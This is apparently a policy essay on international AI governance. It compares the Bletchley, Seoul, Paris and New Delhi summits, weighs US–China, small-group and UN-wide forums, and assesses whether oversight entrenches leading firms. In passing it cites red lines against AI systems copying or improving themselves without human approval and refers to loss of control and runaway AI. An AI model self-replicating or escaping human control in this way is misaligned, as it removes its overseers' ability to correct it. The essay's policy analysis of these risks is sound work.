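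The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The meetings are good evidence that Western and Chinese experts can agree on detailed limits. However, nobody there had to decide whether to give up a national lead in AI, and most participants had no frontier product to sell.

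### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Most international discussion of frontier AI outside the UN has taken place at a series of summits that Britain began in 2023. The summits' official titles show how much the agenda changed.

| Summit | Title | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on frontier risks, including catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed |
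| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety commitments from 16 companies | Signed the leaders' declaration | Did not sign the governments' texts |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, still called the Paris meeting "the third summit on AI safety", although "safety" was no longer in the title, as The Logic noted. The official text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), lists access, jobs, energy and market concentration among its priorities. It also lists several qualities that AI should have, including safety, openness and transparency.

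The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a growing industry, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, while Britain cited its national interest. Early counts of the signatories ranged from 58 to 61, about twice the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley. More than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

As the summits grew, their texts placed lighter demands on the companies that build frontier AI. The larger membership probably contributed, because countries without a frontier laboratory have more to say about jobs and access than about controlling new models. The host governments' choice of themes also contributed, and France in particular used its summit to attract investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI in February 2025.

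The agenda changed again after the break-ins of summer 2026. When Macron gathered leaders in November, the text once again covered loss of control, and Britain signed it. But fewer than 20 governments joined him, rather than 60. No summit has yet addressed loss of control, as Bletchley did, with attendance as broad as New Delhi's.

### Two states, a small group or all 193?

Two states can move fastest if they want to. The United States and China announced an incident channel about four months after they agreed to hold a dialogue. Macron's declaration came just under five months after leaders and AI companies held talks at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The UN appointed the members of its scientific panel 17 months after promising to create it. Nobody has agreed on a binding limit for frontier AI, so these figures don't measure how long that would take.

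Two governments can also keep a secret better than many can. Suppose each government that receives details of an unrepaired software fault has a 1% chance of leaking them. Assuming leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 2% with two governments, 18% with 20 and 86% with 193. The real chance will differ between governments, but the risk clearly grows with membership. This applies mainly to details that help an attacker. Once engineers have a repair, secrecy does more harm than good because every country needs to know about the repair.

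| | United States and China | Small group | All 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Incident channel | Paris Call | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
| Speed | Fast while relations hold | Fairly fast | Slow |
| Secrecy | Best | Depends on the members | Poor |
| Legitimacy | Two governments decide for everyone | Most countries are absent | Highest |
| Means of enforcement | Each can respond to the other's breach | Market access, chips and national law | National law, or a Security Council decision |

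An agreement between only the United States and China would have weak legitimacy, and neither state has much reason to care about harm to third countries. They could agree to report only attacks on each other's networks, which would leave Australia no better off than it was in June.

Choosing the members of a small group is difficult, even if such a group looks like a sensible compromise. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the United States, China, France and Canada were at the forefront of AI and "must join forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. The Scientific Panel's figures on notable models give his list little support, because every other country is far behind the United States and China. A group of four that included Canada but not Britain or South Korea would be difficult to defend on technical grounds.

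The existing small groups lack at least one of the two states that matter most. The Paris Call includes neither, although it includes three of the largest American AI companies. A group could also build its own frontier AI, as Bengio and several research institutes proposed in a blueprint published by the Paris Peace Forum (2025). The participating countries would pool computing power, data and talent. That would make them less dependent on American companies, but it would add another competitor to the race unless they also agreed to limits.

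The United States also works through small groups. In November 2026, it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The declaration provides for working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. Of the nine partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, and Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call. These five could raise incident reporting in a forum that the United States already supports. China would probably see any result as part of the competition over chips.

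Even a small group of governments could enforce rules effectively. The Netherlands, which signed both appeals, is home to ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. Governments could in principle sell such equipment only to countries that accept safety rules. But the United States and its allies already restrict these sales to slow China down, so Beijing would have little reason to believe that complying would end the restrictions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it is unclear how anyone will enforce even the existing Paris commitments.

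Only the full UN membership can claim to speak for the people a runaway AI system might harm. The UN is also the only forum where most of the countries that will buy AI meet those that sell it. But 193 governments should not handle the details of an ongoing attack, and the two largest AI states will not let them decide what may be built. It makes more sense to divide the work. The United States and China can warn each other within hours, countries with testing institutes can compare methods, and the full membership can agree on common definitions and decide who else must receive a warning, since the two powers would otherwise have no duty to tell anyone else.

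### Would oversight help the wrong people?

Huang's complaint about Amodei is an example of the fear that regulation entrenches the leading companies. That fear has a real basis, because an independent evaluation that costs $10 million would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 50% to that of a $20 million one. Regulators can avoid much of this by exempting smaller projects. If projects under $100 million were exempt, the evaluation would never add more than 10%. The public repository of tests that the Paris Call proposes would also save newcomers from inventing their own.

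The list of signatories does not fit very well with the theory that large companies support rules to keep out smaller rivals. Google and Meta, two of the richest companies in the industry, did not sign, while much smaller ones such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia did. This is weak evidence, because a voluntary declaration places little burden on its signatories, and the same companies might react differently to a licence they had to pay for. The fear that rules will shut out competitors is most justified for licensing, since a regulator that can refuse entry to the market can also protect the companies already in it.

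How much oversight would slow the leader depends on the rule. Suppose an American company is 26 weeks ahead of a Chinese rival and must spend four weeks on tests before each release, while the rival does not. The lead falls to 22 weeks and stays there, because engineers can work on the next model while testers examine the last one. If the rule instead stops all development for four weeks with every model, and the company builds three models a year, it loses 12 weeks a year and its lead disappears in a little over two years. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against pauses than against tests. If both countries follow the same rule, neither kind of delay changes the gap much, but the leader then needs a way to verify that the rival complies.

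The two complaints also partly conflict, because a limit that lets rivals catch up with the leading companies does not entrench those companies. Both can be true only if the rules shut out small domestic competitors while foreign ones escape them, which is a good argument against applying strict rules in one country alone.

The United States has reason to worry that an international body with many powers and few limits on them could hand power to rivals. Inspectors might steal secrets, and China could fill important posts or win votes with the support of countries it helps. The United States has less reason to fear the institution in the Norwegian-Finnish call, which could convene states but not command them. The United States would also keep its Security Council veto.

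A government that stays out of these talks takes a risk, as the United States found when it voted against the Scientific Panel's membership and lost. If other governments agree on tests and incident rules without the United States, they can still impose them on any company that wants to sell in their markets, including American companies.
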